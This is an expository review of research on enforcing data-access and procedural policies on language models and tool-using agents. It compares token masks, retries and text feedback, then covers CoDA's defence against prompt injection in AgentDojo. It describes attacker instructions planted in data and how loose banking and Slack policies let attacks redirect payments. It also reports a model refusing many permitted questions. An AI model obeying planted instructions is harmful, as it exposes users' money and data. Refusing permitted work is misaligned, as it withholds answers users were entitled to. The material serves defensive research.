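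The retry method's software could already recognise violations, because its feedback names the misused columns. The remaining 0.39% leakage, or four questions, seems to occur because the method returns the last attempt even when it fails the check. Raising the limit from three retries to ten made no difference to those four. The feedback quotes the model's previous query, and the model always picks its most likely token. Once it repeats a query, it gets the same prompt again and probably keeps producing the same query.

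According to the study's appendix, the software checked IterGen's finished queries against the same policy and replaced any that violated it with a refusal. That should have reduced leakage to zero, but the tables report 2.32% for Qwen 7B on Spider-CU and 6.98% on BIRD-CU. Either this step wasn't applied to these results or it missed some violations. If it had worked, IterGen would have matched PCC-SQL on leakage with 55.80% coverage.

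The better argument for the mask is therefore its coverage, which is 33 to 39 points higher than that of exact refusal. Retries hardly raise coverage. Three retries reduced leakage by about 30 points compared with direct prompting, but 21 of those points became refusals, 9 became unusable queries and only 0.1 became safe queries. With DeepSeek, 34% of questions ended in an unusable query after retries. The mask acts earlier, when the model can still choose another column or put the forbidden one inside AVG.

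### Whether the recovered queries are useful

A query counts as recovered if it runs and obeys the policy. If a user asks for everyone's salary, a query that returns the average by department would count, and so would one that returns a list of names. The average might help the user, but the list doesn't answer the question. Nobody scored the recovered queries for usefulness, so a recovery rate of 88% doesn't mean that 88% of these users got something useful.

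Execution accuracy gives some idea, although it covers only permitted questions. With three retries, Qwen 7B returned a compliant query for about 508 of the 684 permitted questions, and 404 of those queries (about 80%) produced results that matched the reference. With PCC-SQL's mask, it returned a compliant query for about 609 questions, but only 323 (about 53%) matched.

On BIRD-CU, where the questions are harder, the proportions were 39% and 14%. Miyamoto and colleagues argue that PCC-SQL's execution accuracy is within the range of the other methods, so its high coverage can't come from queries that run but don't answer the question. The counts above don't support this argument for Qwen 7B.

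Some of the loss looks avoidable. If the model's top choices form a query that obeys the policy, an exact mask blocks none of those tokens, and the model writes the same query. Such a mask should therefore keep nearly all the correct answers the model gave without it. The drop from 402 with direct prompting to 323 suggests that this mask is stricter than the policy. Unsupported SQL explains part of the drop, since about 8% of the reference queries on Spider-CU use constructs that PCC-SQL rejects, such as combining the results of two queries. It can't explain all the wrong answers, because PCC-SQL refuses those queries instead of changing them.

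With the policy in its prompt, the 32B model refused about 69% of the questions on Spider-CU and leaked on only 4.84%. PCC-SQL raised its coverage from 25.82% to 80.56%. Repairing leaks could account for at most 5 of those 55 percentage points, so most of the gain came from questions that the model would otherwise have refused.

This was partly an improvement, because the model had been refusing permitted questions and its execution accuracy rose from 33.8% to 48.2%. But recovery also rose from 1.43% to 75.14%, so the system answered most of the forbidden questions with some other query. A refusal may have been better for many of those users.

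A stronger model may help more than a better way of enforcing the policy. Claude Opus 4.5 with three retries leaked on 0.48% of Spider-CU questions and answered 76.9% of the permitted ones correctly, compared with 48.2% for the best PCC-SQL result. On BIRD-CU, Claude answered 46.1% correctly and PCC-SQL 18.2%. Adding a final exact check to Claude would eliminate leakage and barely change its accuracy. The models differ, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods, but developers do face this choice. A hosted model with an exact checker may serve users better, though it recovers far fewer alternatives (18.0% on Spider-CU).

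### What the test policies covered

A program, rather than an organisation, assigned the policies in Spider-CU and BIRD-CU in two stages. It first hid columns with labels such as "email", "birth" or "address", and made columns containing names public. It then classified the remaining columns by how the reference queries used them. Columns that linked tables became ConditionOnly, columns that appeared only inside aggregates became AggregateOnly, and the rest became public. The researchers inspected 40 assignments and judged 36 plausible and 4 borderline.

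This method barely tests the salary example. A column became AggregateOnly only if the reference queries never selected it or filtered on it, so those queries rarely broke that policy. On Spider-CU, they contained 451 forbidden uses of a column, including 274 of ConditionOnly columns, 154 of hidden columns and only 23 of AggregateOnly columns. On BIRD-CU, no forbidden use involved an AggregateOnly column. Many of the violations therefore concern columns that link tables, typically ID numbers, rather than pay or other sensitive figures.

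The guarantee also covers only part of SQL. It excludes set operations, named subqueries, window functions and CASE expressions. About 92% of the reference queries in the two collections fit within the supported part, but a company's own reports may use the excluded features more often.

### The same policy as advice or as a mask

PCC-SQL differs from its baselines in several ways, which makes the effect of the token mask hard to isolate. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. The paper's software applies a written company procedure to an agent's tool calls and can deliver the same rules in two forms.

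The procedure in their running example covers business travel. The agent must check the distance before booking anything, may not book a flight for a trip under 500 km, and may book business class only with an urgent reason and no economy seat available. A language model translates the manual once into formal rules about the order of calls and about their arguments. The first of the travel rules becomes:

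¬(train booking or flight booking) W distance check

The symbol ¬ means "not", and W means that the ban lasts until the distance check happens, or for the whole task if it never does. Software uses these rules to work out in advance which calls are unsafe in each situation and which bring the task closer to completion. While the agent works, a second model, the labeler, turns the user's request and any free-text tool results into values that the rules can use.

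In the text version, the software checks each complete call. If the call breaks a rule, the software doesn't run it. Instead, it sends the agent the relevant sentence of the manual and suggests an allowed call.

The token version also changes the probabilities as the agent writes a call. A token gets this weight before the software rescales everything to sum to 1:

- 0, if the token can lead only to unsafe calls
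- p + ηb, if it continues a call that makes progress
- p, otherwise

Here p is the model's probability for the token, η is 0.5 in the tests, and b starts at 1 and rises each time the agent fails to make the useful call. Suppose the probabilities are 0.8 for a booking, 0.1 for the distance check and 0.1 for a harmless call. The mask removes the booking and the boost raises the distance check to 0.6, so the agent checks the distance in 86% of runs. If it makes the harmless call first, b rises to 2, and the chance that it checks the distance next is 92% with the same starting probabilities.

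The boost adds to a call's probability instead of multiplying its odds, as the biases discussed earlier do, so it can make a call likely even if its original probability was near zero.

Both versions check the finished call. The token version needs this check because it constrains each argument separately, and two arguments that are safe individually may be forbidden together. The final check, rather than the mask, stops unsafe calls from running, so the comparison mostly shows which form of guidance helps the agent finish its task within the rules.

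Anand and colleagues tested four open models on MANTRA, a collection of procedural tasks in four domains. A run succeeded if the agent completed the task and followed the manual. The table gives simple averages over the four domains, in percent. The last two columns show how often all five runs of a task succeeded.

| Model | No control | Text | Token | All five: text | All five: token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
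| Llama 3.1 8B | 28 | 55 | 57 | 21 | 42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 47 | 72 | 66 | 56 | 48 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 62 | 68 | 65 | 60 | 49 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46 | 66 | 63 | 62 | 49 |

Both versions helped every model on average, but text feedback did better for all except Llama. Small gaps may be noise, since two of the study's scores for the same uncontrolled model in the same domain differ by 19 points. Text feedback had a larger lead in consistency, scoring 8 to 13 points higher for the three models other than Llama.

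Llama often ignored the advice. In one task it had to treat a patient with low magnesium. The manual required it to check the food inventory before giving food, but it tried to give milk straight away. The text version blocked the call and told Llama to check the inventory first, but Llama made other calls, tried the milk again and never treated the patient. Under the token version, Llama couldn't write the call to give food, so it checked the inventory, found cheese and gave the patient that.

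But on a second benchmark, AgentOrca, the text version did better than the token version in both domains with all four models, including Llama. Llama succeeded in all five runs on 76% of banking tasks with text and 43% with tokens.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the token version also includes the boosts and runs without top-p. Anand and colleagues turned top-p off so that it wouldn't remove tokens the software was meant to keep. Without it, very unlikely tokens can still be sampled, which may have reduced the token version's accuracy.

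The token version was also slower. On the airline tasks, Llama averaged 1.0 second per call with text and 1.8 with tokens, and it proposed 6.3 calls per task with text and 27.9 with tokens. Multiplying these gives about 6 seconds per task for text and 51 for tokens. The same calculation for Qwen3 gives about 70 seconds and 204. The study calls the added delay of both versions negligible, which is fair only per call and for the slower models.

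Blocking an action without offering guidance can leave an agent unable to finish its task. AgentSpec, a rival system that blocks calls by rule, stopped a forbidden business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but offered no alternative, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight. A token mask by itself gives no reasons either, which is another reason to combine it with a description of what the agent may do.

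Formal rules also don't remove the dependence on language models. In one domain, Qwen3's rate of succeeding in all three runs ranged from 34% to 68%, depending on which model translated the manual. In another, replacing GPT-4.1 as the labeler with an ordinary open model cut Qwen3's rate from 80% to between 2% and 7%. Using a small model trained for labeling brought the rate up to 68%.

MENTOR applies one manual to everybody, so it tests procedures rather than permissions for individual users. It controls only tool calls, not the agent's prose. The token version also has to match each model's tool-call format.

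### A policy applied while a model revises

Diffusion language models start from a sequence of blank or random tokens and revise many positions at once over a series of steps, instead of writing from left to right. A tool call may therefore have a recipient before it has a settled tool name, and a later step can change either.

Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed Up For*, enforce policies on such models with a system called CoDA. It defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or message the agent reads. The policy depends on the user's task. If the user asks the agent to share a report with Alice, the policy might allow the document-sharing tool with Alice as the only recipient.

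At each revision step, CoDA does the following:

1. The model predicts probabilities for every position in the finished output.
2. The software takes the most likely token at each position and looks for the parts that the policy covers, such as tool names, recipients and web addresses.
3. It masks the tokens that don't fit an authorised value and leaves the other positions unchanged.
4. The model uses the corrected probabilities for its next revision.

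A prefix tree stops the model from mixing the parts of two authorised names, such as "Al-ice" and "B-ob", into "Al-ob". When a correction changes the tool name, the software can clear the old tool's arguments and let the model write new ones. A left-to-right mask can't do this without backtracking.

The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks in Slack, banking, travel and office software while attackers plant instructions in the data. The attacker could rewrite each planted instruction up to 100 times in response to what the agent did. Cardei and colleagues compared two kinds of policy, ideal and inferred. People drafted the ideal policies with a model's help and revised them over several rounds, partly using test results. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each wrote inferred policies in a single attempt, from the user's request, the tool descriptions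 and the available constraint types. Neither kind was based on the attacks.

The table gives results for DiffusionGemma, the stronger of the two models tested in full. Each cell shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, then the percentage of user tasks completed under attack. Ranges cover results across the three models that wrote policies.

| Tasks | No policy | Ideal policy | Inferred policies | Ideal policy, last step only |
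|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 95.2 / 62.9 | 0 / 66.7 | 0 / 48.2–51.9 | 1.6 / 35.5 |
| Office | 28.6 / 50.0 | 0 / 51.7 | 0 / 45.8–54.2 | 0 / 42.9 |
| Travel | 74.1 / 25.2 | 0 / 68.8 | 0 / 60.0–65.7 | 0 / 60.0 |
| Banking | 77.8 / 54.2 | 0 / 44.4 | 9.0–12.5 / 50.7–54.9 | 0 / 0 |

With ideal policies, no attack succeeded on either model. The defended agent also completed more tasks than the undefended one in three of the four suites. The gain was largest in Travel, where attacks had been disrupting the undefended agent's work. These results are an upper limit on what to expect, because the researchers refined the policies during development.

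The last column supports enforcing a policy during generation. When the same ideal policy was applied only at the final revision step, the model completed far fewer tasks, and none in Banking. Applying the policy that late changes tokens when the model has no steps left to repair the rest of the call, whereas a normal output filter would refuse the call or ask the model to try again. The result therefore shows that leaving steps for repairs helps, but not whether CoDA would beat a good checker with retries.

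With ideal policies, an average Slack task took 6.2 seconds, about the same as without a policy, while an office task took 18.6 seconds instead of 6.3. A model took between 5 and 9 seconds on average to write each policy, and a full set of 97 cost between $0.77 and $3.86.

The banking results depended on the policy. The agent completed more tasks under the inferred policies than under the ideal ones, but about one in ten attacks succeeded. With a simpler defence that relied on prompts, the agent completed slightly more tasks than under any of the policies and only 6.25% of attacks succeeded, so a hard block with the wrong policy leaked more than a soft defence.

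The likely cause is that CoDA's banking rules leave the recipient unrestricted when the software can't tell which accounts are authorised. In one banking task, the user asks for a refund to an account number given in the request. Claude Opus 5 allowed the agent to look up recent transactions and send money, and the software restricted the recipient to that account. But if a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the request contains no account number, so an agent that is allowed to send money can send it to the attacker.

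The Slack rules have the same default. In Travel and the office tasks, the software instead withholds the call until it has an authorised value. With both models, every successful attack on an inferred policy, whether fixed or adaptive, was in Banking or Slack.
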